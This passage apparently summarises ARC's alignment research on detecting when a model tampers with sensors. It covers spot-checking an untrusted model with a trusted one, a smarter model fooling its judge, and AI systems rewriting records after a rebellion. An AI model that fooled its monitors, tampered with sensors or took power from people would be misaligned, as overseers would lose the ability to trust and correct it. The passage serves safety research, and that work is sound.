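A more modest option is to spot-check $U$ with $T$. If $T$ checks a random 1% of $U$'s answers, $U$ will give an average of 100 harmful answers for each one $T$ catches. That might be acceptable for small frauds but not for a catastrophe. ARC raises a problem besides slowness in the related case where the trusted system only judges $U$'s outputs. A model smarter than its judge could find ways to fool it.

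### If no detector exists

ARC's general reply to doubts about whether an efficient detector exists is that other approaches also fail without one. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* describes a case where people have perfect labels for every situation, however complex, and use them to train a reporter, a network that reads a model's internal state and outputs whether people are really safe. If no efficient program can distinguish real safety from sensor tampering, gradient descent can't find one even with these labels. The model would not contain the knowledge people were trying to extract.

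Interpretability would face the same limit. ARC points out that people might fully understand a model's calculation and still have no practical way to tell which mechanism produced a prediction, just as someone can understand Fermat's test without being able to spot a Carmichael number. Methods in which AI systems debate before a human judge would also struggle if the best plans came from a predictor that nobody could question. The result might then be a safe system that is less capable than an unsafe alternative, which would be a problem if competitors used the alternative.

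The reply succeeds against anyone who would drop anomaly detection in favour of training an honest reporter solely because no efficient test may exist. It doesn't help if a test exists but is hard to find. Labelled examples could then be decisive, as they are in Kaneko's theorem, and a reporter trained on them might succeed where a detector with only a trusted set fails. The reply also doesn't rule out slow tests, which people could still run before a few especially important decisions.

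Some approaches need no such test. People could install so many redundant sensors, and study their weaknesses so thoroughly, that tampering becomes harder than doing the task. ARC is wary of relying on this. If a model treats "sensor reading" as whatever ends up stored in a data centre, AI systems could rewrite the records after a successful rebellion. The world would also be unstable if only the balance of physical power kept the most capable AI systems from tampering.

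A less demanding goal is to make the sensors hard to tamper with by accident. Any system that proposed successful tampering would then probably have to be aiming at it, and this aim might be detectable even if the model that predicts the sensor readings treats tampering and the intended outcome alike. ARC regards detecting the aim as the main obstacle, because a system might also learn to propose successful plans without distinguishing the two. But ARC has not found an easy way to turn the primality example into a case of this kind, which suggests that the problem may be different.

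ARC also considers checking directly whether a model knows what is going on, for example by monitoring how hard it is for the model to answer questions about the world honestly. A model that could not tell a real face from tampered footage would have a strangely weak grasp of what a face is. ARC resists calling such a model confused rather than misaligned while "knowledge" remains so vague, because the model could still take power away from people without knowing it.
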